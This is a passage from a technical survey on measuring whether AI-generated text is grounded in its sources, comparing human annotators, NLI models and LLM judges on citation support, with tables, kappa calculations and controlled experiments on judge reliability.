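With only a yes-or-no label, annotators must mark a partly supported statement as either supported or unsupported. Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation*, give the example of a statement that Macquarie Island is the most humid place in Australia and lies in the Southern Ocean off Tasmania. The cited page confirms the humidity but not the location.

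They tested seven metrics on 12,681 pairs of statements and citations from AI search engines. People had labelled 6,616 of the citations as giving full support, 1,445 as giving partial support and 4,620 as giving none. The table shows how well four of the metrics separated each pair of labels, measured by ROC-AUC in percent. AutoAIS is the T5 model from *TRUE*. BERTScore measures how similar the words of two texts are in meaning but doesn't test entailment.

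| Metric | Full or none | Full or partial | Partial or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS | 92.7 | 82.3 | 74.2 |
| BERTScore | 91.9 | 75.9 | 79.9 |
| AlignScore | 91.0 | 81.4 | 70.5 |
| SummaC, zero-shot | 78.4 | 73.0 | 58.1 |

AutoAIS is very good at distinguishing full support from no support but much worse at recognising partial support. A binary benchmark would hide this weakness. With the label proportions above, AutoAIS would score about 89 if partial support counted as supported, and about 90 if it counted as unsupported, because partial cases make up less than a quarter of the unsupported class. Several datasets in LLM-AggreFact, including WiCE and LFQA, count partial support as unsupported, so their "unsupported" claims range from pure invention to sentences with one unsupported detail.

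Like these older metrics, LLM judges disagree with people mainly about partial support. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with trained human assessors on cited sentences from 45 question-answering systems, using the same three labels. GPT-4o and the assessors agreed on 56% of the 6,742 sentences that the assessors judged from scratch. In more than four-fifths of the disagreements, one of them had chosen "partial". GPT-4o used that label for 36% of the sentences and the assessors for 25%, while the assessors chose "no support" about twice as often as GPT-4o.

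Disagreement about single sentences matters less when an evaluator averages scores over many sentences. GPT-4o and the assessors ranked the 45 systems similarly, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79.

### Unsupported or untrue?

Careful, consistent annotators can also judge something different from what a verifier checks. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares two criteria for what counts as an error. Both check an answer against *R*, the short reference answer that comes with a question.

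- **Reference faithfulness**: an answer contains an error if *R* fails to imply any of its claims.
- **Factual correctness**: an answer contains an error if *R* contradicts any of its claims, or if a specific detail such as a name or date is false.

Suppose the question is what colour the sky is on a clear day, and the reference is "Blue". The answer "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" passes on factual correctness but fails on reference faithfulness.

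An annotator labelled 900 answers for factual correctness, looking facts up where necessary. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of them, with a kappa of 0.81 between the two. LLM judges then labelled the answers under each criterion in turn. The table shows the range of their kappa with the first annotator across answers from three models.

| Judge | Told to flag unsupported claims | Told to flag contradicted or false claims |
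|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 to 0.31 | 0.62 to 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19 to 0.53 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 to 0.74 | 0.71 to 0.76 |

GPT-5.4 scores very poorly in one column and well in the other, although the answers and labels are the same in both. The second prompt changed the criterion, but it was also longer and included a decision tree, so Valjakka and colleagues tested the two changes separately on GPT-5-mini. With short prompts, changing only the criterion raised the model's kappa from 0.41 to 0.71. Adding the decision tree then raised it only to 0.74.

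An NLI model did worst, with a kappa of about 0.05 or less. It rejected 468 of the 499 answers that the annotator had accepted. That makes it useless for checking whether answers are true, but many of the rejections may be correct as judgments of groundedness, because the answers contained information that the reference didn't.

Claude Opus 4.7's steady scores might not be a strength. Under the first prompt, it was supposed to use only the reference and flag anything unsupported, but its labels matched a truth-based annotation almost as well as they did under the second prompt. It was probably failing to flag claims that were true but not in the reference, the same mistake LLM judges made with the asteroid Ryugu.

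The two criteria give unusually different results here because the references are so short that almost any full sentence goes beyond them. A long source document would support more of what an answer adds. Still, a high kappa between annotators shows only that they applied the same criterion, and a reader has to check the annotation instructions to find out which one.

### When models dispute the labels

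To look for wrong labels, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had a group of four LLMs relabel 640 examples from four of the datasets in *TRUE*. Two of the researchers then judged the examples on which the models and the original label disagreed, without seeing either label. They concluded that 6% to 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. For example, annotators had rejected a sentence saying that Hillary Clinton was the nominee in 2016, which the source states outright.

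The models were right in a little under half of their disagreements with the human labels. They were right more often when they were more confident, and above 95% confidence, more than two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong.

The corrections raised GPT-4's ROC-AUC from 0.81 to 0.93 and lowered an NLI model's from 0.93 to 0.91, which reversed their ranking. This comparison somewhat favours LLMs. The experts checked only the labels that the LLMs disputed, so any mistakes the LLMs shared with the annotators remained. The NLI model had also trained on examples with uncorrected labels, and may have learned the annotators' mistakes.

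*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reports much stronger support for the models. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked news summaries from two datasets, QAGS-C and SummEval. Each model gave a reason for its decision and quoted the first unsupported passage it found. Two of the authors reviewed 141 cases in which the two models and the original label did not all agree. When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from QAGS-C (71%) and 55 of 63 from SummEval (87%).

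Unlike the experts in the study by Nahum and colleagues, these adjudicators saw the original label and the models' reasons before deciding. The original annotators had given no reasons for their labels. When the adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote settled the case, and two of the five votes came from the two models.

The detailed results fit the suspicion that the reasons persuaded the adjudicators. In 101 of the 141 cases, at least one model had quoted a passage as unsupported, and the adjudicators labeled 94 of those cases "error". In the other 40, only the original annotators had reported an error, and the adjudicators labeled just 13 "error".

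This too has an innocent explanation, which is that an error is much easier to confirm than to find. Anyone who is shown "six points clear" next to the source can see that it is wrong. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) argues for using models in annotation on these grounds, saying that people label faster and better when they have an explanation they can verify. This reasoning applies best to contradictions. Whether a loose paraphrase goes too far is a matter of judgement, and a fluent argument could easily sway an annotator.

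Even seeing a model's label alone may influence human assessors. In the study by Thakur and colleagues, assessors who saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own matched it 72% of the time, compared with 56% for those who labeled without seeing it. The two groups judged sentences from different topics, so seeing the label may not account for the whole difference.

GPT-4o also did well without this advantage. Another person relabelled 537 of the disagreements from scratch, and matched GPT-4o in about half of them and the original assessor in about a third. Some of the assessors' mistakes came from being too strict. For example, one assessor found no support for a sentence saying Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19, although the passage gives both ages.

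Models catch real labelling mistakes, but the 71% and 87% figures are probably too high. The figure was nearer half in the two blind studies, though those used older models and different texts. To measure the effect of persuasion, researchers would have to give the same disputed cases to two groups of adjudicators and hide the models' reasons from one group.

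## What happens when several methods score the same outputs

Two studies can report different groundedness scores because they measured different outputs, used different verifiers, or both. When several verifiers score the same outputs, any difference in the scores comes from the verifiers. The comparison therefore shows how much a reported score depends on the choice of verifier, but it can't show which verifier is right unless people have also labelled the outputs.

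### Five verifiers, one set of citations

In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models answer scientific questions that draw on several papers. The models ran alone and inside two published literature-review systems, OpenScholar and PaperQA2. Five verifiers then judged whether each cited passage supported the sentence that cited it.

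Depending on the verifier, the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Measures of process faithfulness vary similarly. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), three classifiers rated 70%, 74% and 83% of the same 10,276 cases as faithful.

To see how strict each verifier was, Goo and colleagues ran all five on 208 human-labelled pairs from SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims and abstracts. The abstract supports the claim in 137 pairs and refutes it in 71.

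| Verifier | Support recall | Specificity | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check citations | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| OpenScholar's own citation judge | 0.50 | 0.92 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| RAGAS | 0.30 | 0.96 | – |
| DeBERTa, an NLI model | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

DeBERTa rejects three-quarters of the supported claims, and AttrScore accepts nearly half of the refuted ones. Their ROC-AUCs, which don't depend on a threshold, are almost equal, so the two verifiers differ mainly in their thresholds. Raising AttrScore's threshold would make it behave much like DeBERTa.

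A system with an unsupported rate of 3% in one paper and a system with a rate of 18% in another may be equally good, so Goo and colleagues warn against comparing papers that used different verifiers or protocols.

### Disagreement about which citations to flag

If the verifiers ranked citations identically and differed only in their thresholds, a strict verifier would flag everything a lenient one flags, plus more. Goo and colleagues compared three of the verifiers on 300 citations from the models' answers. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

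| Pair | Citations each flags | Flagged by both | Flagged by both if only thresholds differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 | 13 |
| AttrScore and DeBERTa | 13 and 53 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-4o and DeBERTa | 20 and 53 | 11 | 20 |

*Negative-specific agreement* measures this overlap as twice the number of citations both verifiers flag, divided by their total number of flags. It is 10/33, or 0.30, for AttrScore and GPT-4o, and 0.27 and 0.30 for the other pairs.

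Different thresholds, the explanation Goo and colleagues give, account for only part of these low values. If the methods had ranked the citations identically, agreement would have been 0.79 between AttrScore and GPT-4o but only 0.39 between AttrScore and DeBERTa, because one of that second pair flags four times as many citations as the other. Thresholds therefore account for most of AttrScore's disagreement with DeBERTa but little of its disagreement with GPT-4o.

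The similar ROC-AUCs are consistent with this, because verifiers can make about the same number of ranking mistakes without making the same ones. The overlaps are still larger than the roughly one, two and four citations expected by chance. But nobody labelled these 300 citations, so there is no way to tell which verifier's flags are better.

Differences in strictness explain more of the disagreement in *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026), which audits a search tool that summarises Reddit discussions. On the same 2,000 claims, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B flagged 28.8% as unsupported and a GPT-4o-mini judge flagged 11.0%. Both flagged the same 8.7%, so MiniCheck flagged about four-fifths of the claims the judge flagged, plus another 20.1% of all claims.

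Goyal and colleagues treat the 8.7% as a conservative signal of unsupported claims. The true rate could be lower, though, because both verifiers could wrongly reject the same claim, such as one that sums up several comments.

### High agreement with low kappa

Verifiers can agree on nearly every sentence and still have a low Cohen's kappa. In this invented example, two verifiers, A and B, each check 100 sentences from two sources of text.

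| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Neither flags | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly grounded text | 1 | 4 | 4 | 91 | 92% | 0.16 |
| Half-grounded text | 46 | 4 | 4 | 46 | 92% | 0.84 |

On the mostly grounded text, each verifier flags 5 sentences in 100. They would agree by chance 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the time, so 92% agreement is barely above chance. On the half-grounded text, chance agreement is only 50%.

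The low kappa in the example reflects a real problem. Between them, the verifiers flag nine sentences of the mostly grounded text, and they agree on only one. For anyone who plans to review or delete flagged sentences, that disagreement matters more than the 91 sentences neither verifier flags. Researchers often call a low kappa despite high agreement the "kappa paradox" and disregard the low value. Goo and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently and ranges from 0.78 to 0.91 on their 300 citations, where kappa is between 0.22 and 0.26. Reporting the four counts is more informative than reporting any single statistic.

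Kappa is useless when one side gives every item the same label. Human raters reviewed 25 claims rejected by the verifier in *VERITYGATE* (2026), a framework for verifying text about structured data. A majority of raters agreed with 22 of the rejections, or 88%. Because the verifier had rejected all 25 claims, the agreement expected by chance is also 88%, so kappa is zero however good the rejections are.

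### Carrying error rates to new data

If a verifier's support recall and specificity are known, they should predict how much it will flag. Let *p* be the true share of unsupported claims. The verifier wrongly flags some of the supported claims and correctly flags some of the unsupported ones:

measured unsupported rate = (1 − *p*)(1 − support recall) + *p* × specificity

Suppose 5% of the citations in the models' answers are unsupported. If both methods have the same error rates as on SciFact, AttrScore should flag 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.54, or about 12% of the citations, and DeBERTa should flag 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.97, or about 76%.

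| Verifier | Predicted rate at *p* = 5% | Lowest rate possible at any *p* | Rate on the 300 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore | 12% | 10% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 54% | 7% |
| DeBERTa | 76% | 75% | 18% |

No value of *p* makes these predictions match the observed flag rates. The formula is a weighted average of (1 − support recall) and specificity, so its result can't fall below the smaller of the two. Every verifier's observed flag rate was below the minimum calculated from its SciFact error rates.

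DeBERTa flagged 18% of the citations overall. If it flags unsupported citations more often than supported ones, it flagged at most 18% of the supported ones, so its support recall was at least 82%, compared with 25% on SciFact. This is probably because models stay closer to the wording of the passages they are given than SciFact's claims do to their abstracts.

This weakens one of Goo and colleagues' arguments, that much of the rise from 3% to 18% comes from strict verifiers rejecting good citations. They may be right about the cause, but the recall of 0.25 they cite for DeBERTa can't be evidence for it.

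The same formula can run backwards. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting a judge's score with a method that Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978:

true supported share = (measured supported share + specificity − 1) / (support recall + specificity − 1)

DeBERTa accepted 82.3% of the 300 citations. With its unrounded SciFact figures, the correction gives (0.823 + 0.972 − 1) / (0.248 + 0.972 − 1), or about 360%. This result is impossible, which is a useful sign that the SciFact error rates don't apply to these citations.

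Wrong error rates will often produce a plausible answer instead, and then the result shows no sign of the mistake. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a judge's error rates for a new model assumes the judge behaves the same way on both models' outputs. The correction is also unstable when the divisor is small. DeBERTa's divisor is 0.22, so an error of one point in the measured share moves the corrected share by four or five points. The safest remedy is to have people label a sample of the outputs being measured.

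### A guarantee on missed citations

Goo and colleagues' own answer to unreliable verifiers is a "guard" that limits how many unsupported citations get through. It has three steps:

1. AttrScore checks each sentence against the passage it cites.
2. If the sentence fails, a word-matching search picks another of the supplied passages, and the citation moves there if AttrScore accepts it.
3. If that fails too, the guard flags the sentence for a person to review.

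For example, one sentence said that unsupervised fine-tuning may require further alignment. The cited passage only compared fine-tuning with retrieval, and no other passage supported the sentence, so the guard flagged it.

The guarantee comes from how the guard sets its threshold, using a statistical method called *conformal prediction*. The user chooses α, the share of unsupported citations they can tolerate missing. People label *n* citations as unsupported, and AttrScore scores them. The threshold τ is the *k*th lowest score, where

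*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The guard flags every citation with a score of τ or less.

With 25 labelled citations and α = 0.1, *k* is 23.4 rounded up to 24. The score of a new unsupported citation is equally likely to fall in any of the 26 positions around the 25 labelled scores. In 24 of them it is no higher than τ, so the guard has a 24/26, or 92%, chance of catching the citation. Goo and colleagues got the same 92% in repeated trials with real scores. A simpler threshold, the score below which 90% of the labelled citations fall, caught only 85%.

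The guarantee holds even if the verifier is inaccurate, but a poor verifier has to flag far more good citations to meet it. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples, so the threshold from a particular sample can catch fewer bad citations than guaranteed.

The proof assumes *exchangeability*, which means that new unsupported citations are like further random draws from the pool used to set the threshold. Goo and colleagues built their pool from QASA, a dataset of questions about research papers, by pairing answers with the wrong passages from the same paper. These mismatches are easy to spot, and AttrScore gave them an average score of 0.20. It gave SciFact's refuted claims an average of 0.50, because the abstracts paired with them are on the right topic.

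A threshold set to catch 90% of the QASA mismatches caught only 37% of the refuted SciFact claims. Catching 90% of those claims required raising the threshold, τ, from 0.42 to 0.83. At 0.83 the guard would flag about 46% of the citations in the models' answers, compared with between 2.5% and 6%, depending on the system, at 0.42. Goo and colleagues regard the SciFact claims as close to a worst case, so the catch rate for real bad citations probably lies between 37% and 90%, which is a wide range for a method described as a guarantee.

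They recommend resetting the threshold for each new system after people label at least 200 of its *flagged* citations. This would break the assumption again, because flagged citations have low scores by definition. The sample would leave out the unsupported citations that the guard misses, and the new threshold would be too low. A random sample avoids this problem but requires many labels. If 5% of citations are unsupported, finding 200 of them takes about 4,000 labels.

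### The procedure around the model

A verifier's error rates also depend on how the evaluator uses it. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) tested a smaller relative of Goo and colleagues' DeBERTa model. Its results imply that the smaller model accepted about two-thirds of the supported SciFact claims, while the larger one accepted a quarter. The two studies used different claims from the dataset, but much of the gap probably comes from how they turned the models' probabilities into verdicts.

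Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues picked the five sentences of each source most relevant to the claim and ran the NLI model on each one. They summed the entailment and contradiction probabilities separately, weighting more relevant sentences more heavily, and ignored the neutral probabilities. The verdict was "support" if entailment made up at least 52% of the combined total, "contradict" if contradiction did, and "not enough evidence" otherwise.

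Under this rule, a claim that the source barely addresses can still get a firm verdict. For one claim, the neutral label had 97% of the weighted probability, but the verdict was "support" because entailment made up 55% of the remaining 3%.

The rule did little harm on SciFact, where every claim retained for the test was either supported or contradicted. The NLI model's accuracy there was 74%, and three small LLMs scored between 70% and 78%. On CliniFact, a set of claims about clinical research, about two-thirds of the claims lacked enough evidence. The NLI model's accuracy fell to 27%, while the LLMs scored between 79% and 84%. The NLI model labelled only 47 of the 1,025 "not enough evidence" claims correctly. For most of the rest, it had correctly put more than 90% of the probability on neutral, but the rule discarded that information.

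Across both datasets, the NLI verdict matched each LLM's verdict on only 31% to 38% of claims. When they disagreed, the LLM was correct about 77% of the time. These figures mostly show that this aggregation rule is bad at recognising missing evidence, so they are not strong evidence for LLM judges over NLI models.

The researchers also tried combining the two methods, accepting a "support" or "contradict" verdict only when both gave it and otherwise answering "not enough evidence". For Qwen3, the best of the LLMs, this fixed 11 wrong verdicts but overturned 133 correct ones. However, verdicts that Qwen3 and the NLI model shared were right 91% of the time, compared with 81% for Qwen3 overall, so agreement would work better as a sign of confidence than as a condition for giving a verdict.

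Methods can also disagree because they define support differently. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), RAGAS found at least one unsupported claim in each of 20 responses, including five that the study's author considered clean. An LLM judge with its own rubric agreed with the author on 19 of the 20. RAGAS counted advice, arithmetic on figures from the source, and "I don't have that information" as unsupported. It would probably reject S2 in the drug-trial explanation for the same reason.

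### Search agents

Agents that search for information produce several kinds of text, and each needs a different comparison. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, studied agents that alternate between reasoning and searching before they answer. Their framework, VERITAS, defines three forms of faithfulness:

- **Information-Think**: the reasoning after a search draws validly on the retrieved text.
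- **Think-Search**: a search query follows from the reasoning just before it.
- **Think-Answer**: the last piece of reasoning supports the final answer.

Only Information-Think measures groundedness in the sense used here. In one failure, an agent looking for Louisa Goldman's husband retrieved a biography of a banker born "to Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman", then wrote that the results contained nothing about her husband. An LLM judge scores Information-Think, but its instructions are only to check whether the reasoning "considers" the retrieved information, so reasoning that discusses a document but misreports it might pass.

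Zhou and colleagues compared an NLI model (the T5 model from *TRUE*) with an LLM judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) on Think-Search only. The table shows three of their twelve comparisons.

| Agent and question set | Judge accepts | NLI model accepts | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, Natural Questions | 93.5% | 95.1% | 94.7% | 0.51 (recalculated) |
| DeSA-3B, Natural Questions | 70.5% | 73.4% | 91.0% | 0.77 |
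| DeSA-3B, HotpotQA | 36.1% | 63.6% | 48.8% | 0.05 |

The paper reports a kappa of 0.058 for Search-R1 on Natural Questions, which is inconsistent with its other figures. Chance agreement is 0.935 × 0.951 + 0.065 × 0.049, or 89.2%, and observed agreement is 94.7%, so kappa should be (94.7 − 89.2) / (100 − 89.2), or about 0.51. Seven of the twelve Think-Search kappas have the same kind of inconsistency. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low values to imbalanced labels, but the calculation already accounts for the imbalance.

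They conclude that the NLI model can replace the judge for Think-Search. For Search-R1, the corrected kappa supports this more strongly than the printed one. But for DeSA-3B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several documents, the two methods agree about as often as they would by chance. Here the NLI model accepts far more queries than the judge, although Zhou and colleagues had worried that strict entailment would reject reasonable queries.

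For Think-Answer, Zhou and colleagues compared the NLI model with a text search that checks whether the answer appears in the reasoning. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the text search accepted 81% of answers and the NLI model 58%. Many answers are just a name or a date, while NLI models are trained on full sentences. A manual review found that the NLI model often rejected answers that fitted the reasoning, so they chose the text search. However, the text search would also accept an answer that the reasoning mentions only to rule it out.

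### Rankings of systems

Someone choosing between systems may not need accurate rates if the ranking is correct. The ranking sometimes stays the same when the verifier changes. In the Reddit audit, finance answers had the highest unsupported rate of the four subject areas under both verifiers, at 37.5% with MiniCheck and 13.5% with the LLM judge.

Small differences between models are more likely to change with the judge. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* found a small difference between two models when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rescored the same responses and found many more added claims in both models' answers, and the difference disappeared.

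The order can even reverse. *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (Kabongo and Guigue, 2025) tested six systems that explain why a shopper might like a product. An LLM broke each system's explanation and the shopper's actual review into short statements. The researchers then calculated precision, the share of the explanation that the review supports, in two ways. Here are the results for mobile phones and accessories.

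| System | Precision from LLM judge | Precision from NLI model |
|---|---|---|
| XRec | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Att2Seq | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| CER | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| PETER | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| PEPLER | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| NRT | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The judge ranks XRec first and NRT last, and the NLI model does the opposite. The two methods agree on the order of only one of the 15 pairs of systems, CER and PETER. They also disagree on most pairs in three of the other four product categories, but in the fourth, toys and games, they agree on 11 of the 15.

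Kabongo and Guigue attribute the disagreement to how much text each statement is compared with. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, checks each statement against everything the shopper said. The NLI model checks it against one of the shopper's statements at a time, so it could reject a statement that combines two of them, as with S2 in the drug trial. They also suggest that NRT's NLI score is inflated because NRT makes few statements, and those are common in reviews. That could explain the high NLI score, but not why the judge gives the same statements the lowest score.

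Both methods give low precision scores, but these are weak evidence about groundedness. The systems had to predict the review without seeing it, so a low score may only mean that a system guessed the shopper's opinions wrongly. There are no human labels to show which ranking is better. Running the judge on single pairs of statements, the same input the NLI model gets, would show whether the unit of comparison or the model causes the reversal.

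## Controlled changes to the evidence, the explanation and the instructions

When two verifiers rate the same explanation differently, they usually differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell which difference is responsible. A controlled experiment changes one thing, such as a sentence of the source or the wording of the prompt, and keeps the rest fixed. It can show what affects a verifier's rating and whether a proposed remedy works.

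### Removing some of the evidence

Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *INTEGROUND*, tested what verifiers do when the evidence has a gap. They collected 1,625 statements that each need several pieces of evidence. Of these, 340 are about school science (EntailmentBank), 285 come from Wikipedia (WiCE), and an LLM made the other 1,000 from question-and-answer pairs (500 each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue). Verifiers saw four kinds of evidence:

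| Condition | Evidence supplied | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every piece the statement needs | Entailed |
| Redundant | Every needed piece, plus irrelevant ones | Entailed |
| Incomplete | Only some of the needed pieces, chosen at random | Not entailed |
| Uninformative | A mixture that includes irrelevant pieces and lacks at least one needed piece | Not entailed |

Guessing would be right half the time in each condition. Each cell in the next table gives the accuracy (in percent) with complete evidence, then with incomplete evidence.

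| Verifier | EntailmentBank | WiCE | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger NLI model (DeBERTa) | 76.8 / 83.5 | 45.6 / 97.5 | 82.2 / 93.2 | 43.6 / 98.0 |
| Smaller NLI model (DeBERTa) | 87.1 / 79.4 | 54.7 / 96.1 | 82.2 / 90.2 | 47.6 / 94.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3 / 67.9 | 44.2 / 97.2 | 67.0 / 95.0 | 31.4 / 98.4 |
| GPT-4o | 97.4 / 34.4 | 68.4 / 85.3 | 82.2 / 74.8 | 48.0 / 84.2 |
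| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.7 / 16.8 | 83.2 / 67.0 | 86.6 / 65.4 | 47.6 / 86.6 |

When the evidence in EntailmentBank was incomplete, GPT-4o was right 34.4% of the time, which is worse than random guessing, while the larger NLI model was right 83.5% of the time. The NLI model's tendency to reject statements hurt its performance on WiCE, where it accepted only 45.6% of the fully supported statements, compared with 68.4% for GPT-4o.

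Cheng and colleagues conclude that LLMs fill gaps from their own knowledge and that NLI models are more conservative, but an LLM can be at least as cautious. Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved almost exactly like the larger NLI model on WiCE and was stricter than either NLI model on HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

Some of the "errors" are also debatable. One EntailmentBank statement is that the northern hemisphere will have the most sunlight in summer. It needs three facts, including that a hemisphere of the earth is a kind of place. If the random draw removes only that fact, the correct label becomes "not entailed", though nearly any reader would still accept the statement. GPT-4o's 34.4% therefore includes both cases where the model filled a real gap in the evidence and cases where it read the evidence as most people would. Claude 3 Sonnet, however, was wrong to accept the statement when the only evidence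 was that the northern hemisphere is a hemisphere.

Some of the "fully supported" labels are doubtful too. One MuSiQue statement with this label says that three carmakers opened American assembly plants in 1981. The evidence says they did so a decade after the 1973 oil crisis, and mentions 1981 only as the year of some export restraints. A careful verifier would reject this statement and lose a point. Labels like this may be one reason that no verifier accepted more than 59% of MuSiQue's fully supported statements.

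Irrelevant evidence reduced accuracy much less than missing evidence did. GPT-4o's accuracy on EntailmentBank was 97.4% without irrelevant evidence and 97.1% with it. The main exception was the larger NLI model, whose accuracy on MuSiQue fell from 43.6% to 26.6%. Each piece of evidence in MuSiQue is a whole paragraph, so the additions lengthened a premise that was already long.

Cheng and colleagues tried adding the NLI model's answer to the LLM's prompt and, separately, prompting GPT-4o to check whether the evidence was complete. Both remedies helped LLMs notice gaps but also made them reject more supported statements. On EntailmentBank, the benefit of the second remedy outweighed the harm. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy with incomplete evidence from 34.4% to 62.9% and lowered its accuracy with complete evidence from 97.4% to 88.2%. On WiCE, where GPT-4o was already fairly strict, its accuracy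 with complete evidence fell from 68.4% to 49.8%. Telling a judge to be careful seems to help only if it was too lenient before.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The best newer judges are probably better at noticing missing support, since Gemini 3 Flash accepted under 4% of the PARCEL claims that lacked it, but nobody appears to have rerun this test on them.

### A reference that contradicts the judge's knowledge

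A judge that adds its own knowledge might also reject evidence that conflicts with that knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with short answers. The judge sees a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and must grade the candidate against the reference. The researchers swap the reference for a wrong one. For example, they replace "Shere Khan" with "Bing Russell" as the name of Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. A candidate that answers "Bing Russell" now matches the reference, so the judge should mark it correct.

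They tested 13 judges on about 3,450 questions from four datasets. The table shows results for SciQ, a set of science questions, with references replaced at random by answers of the same type.

| Judge | Accepts a candidate that matches the swapped reference | Rejects the true answer, which no longer matches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 81.2% |
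| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 91.8% |

GPT-4o accepted 96% of candidates that matched the original reference and 14% of those that matched a swapped one. The small reasoning model accepted candidates that matched the swapped reference, but it also wrongly accepted the true answer about three-quarters of the time.

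Two further tests suggest that parametric knowledge caused the drop in accuracy. In one, the researchers chose questions that a judge got wrong and used its wrong answer as the swapped reference. The judge's accuracy hardly changed, so the judges could follow the procedure when the reference matched their own answer. In the other, the drop was smaller for facts that change quickly, which a model probably has weaker beliefs about.

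Lee and colleagues say that the weakness persists in more capable judges. It does persist in larger models within a family, but GPT-5 lost at most three percentage points on any dataset. Training a model to reason seems to help more than making it larger, judging by the two versions of Qwen3-30B.

Asking an older model to reason was no substitute. The table below shows how many accuracy points GPT-4o lost to random swaps under different prompts.

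| Prompt | Natural Questions | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| Use only the reference | 22.5 | 34.1 | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| Worked examples | 33.3 | 49.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Reason step by step | 40.3 | 66.2 | 15.7 | 35.0 |

The direct instruction helped on every dataset, but more than half of the loss remained. Reasoning worsened results on three of the four datasets because GPT-4o generated arguments that the reference was wrong, though it did help when the swapped answer was plausible. Lee and colleagues suggest training judges on examples of such conflicts but did not test this.

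This is the reverse of the Ryugu example, in which judges accepted a true detail that the source did not contain. A judge like GPT-4o might likewise reject a grounded explanation because it repeats a misprint in the source. But a document offers more context than a one-line reference, so the effect may differ in size.

### Evidence that disagrees with itself

Newer judges can also rely too heavily on supplied evidence. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026), the judge checks whether a cited document was still in force on a given date. The documents are internet technical standards (RFCs), and their publisher records which ones have been replaced.

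The researchers took 48 cases in which one document replaced another and wrote answers that cite the old document after its replacement. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence announcing the replacement, so it had to infer it. In some conditions the judge also saw a line from an amendment record. The researchers had deleted half the replacements from this record, so for 24 of the faulty answers the line wrongly listed the old document as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 faults each judge caught.

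| Judge | Documents only | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the record than without it, and this held when the researchers deleted a different random half. In nearly all the misses, the judge passed the answer without comment. When the researchers gave the judges a way to report conflicts between the record and the documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro used it for 14 of the 24 faults, and none of the other judges used it for more than three.

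This may not be a mistake, since the record is part of the supplied evidence and explicitly lists the document as in force, while the replacement is only inferred from two abstracts. A sensible person might trust the record too, but would probably mention the conflict if they noticed it, and most of these judges did not. FActScore avoids the problem by assuming that a source never contradicts itself, but real collections of documents often contain contradictions.

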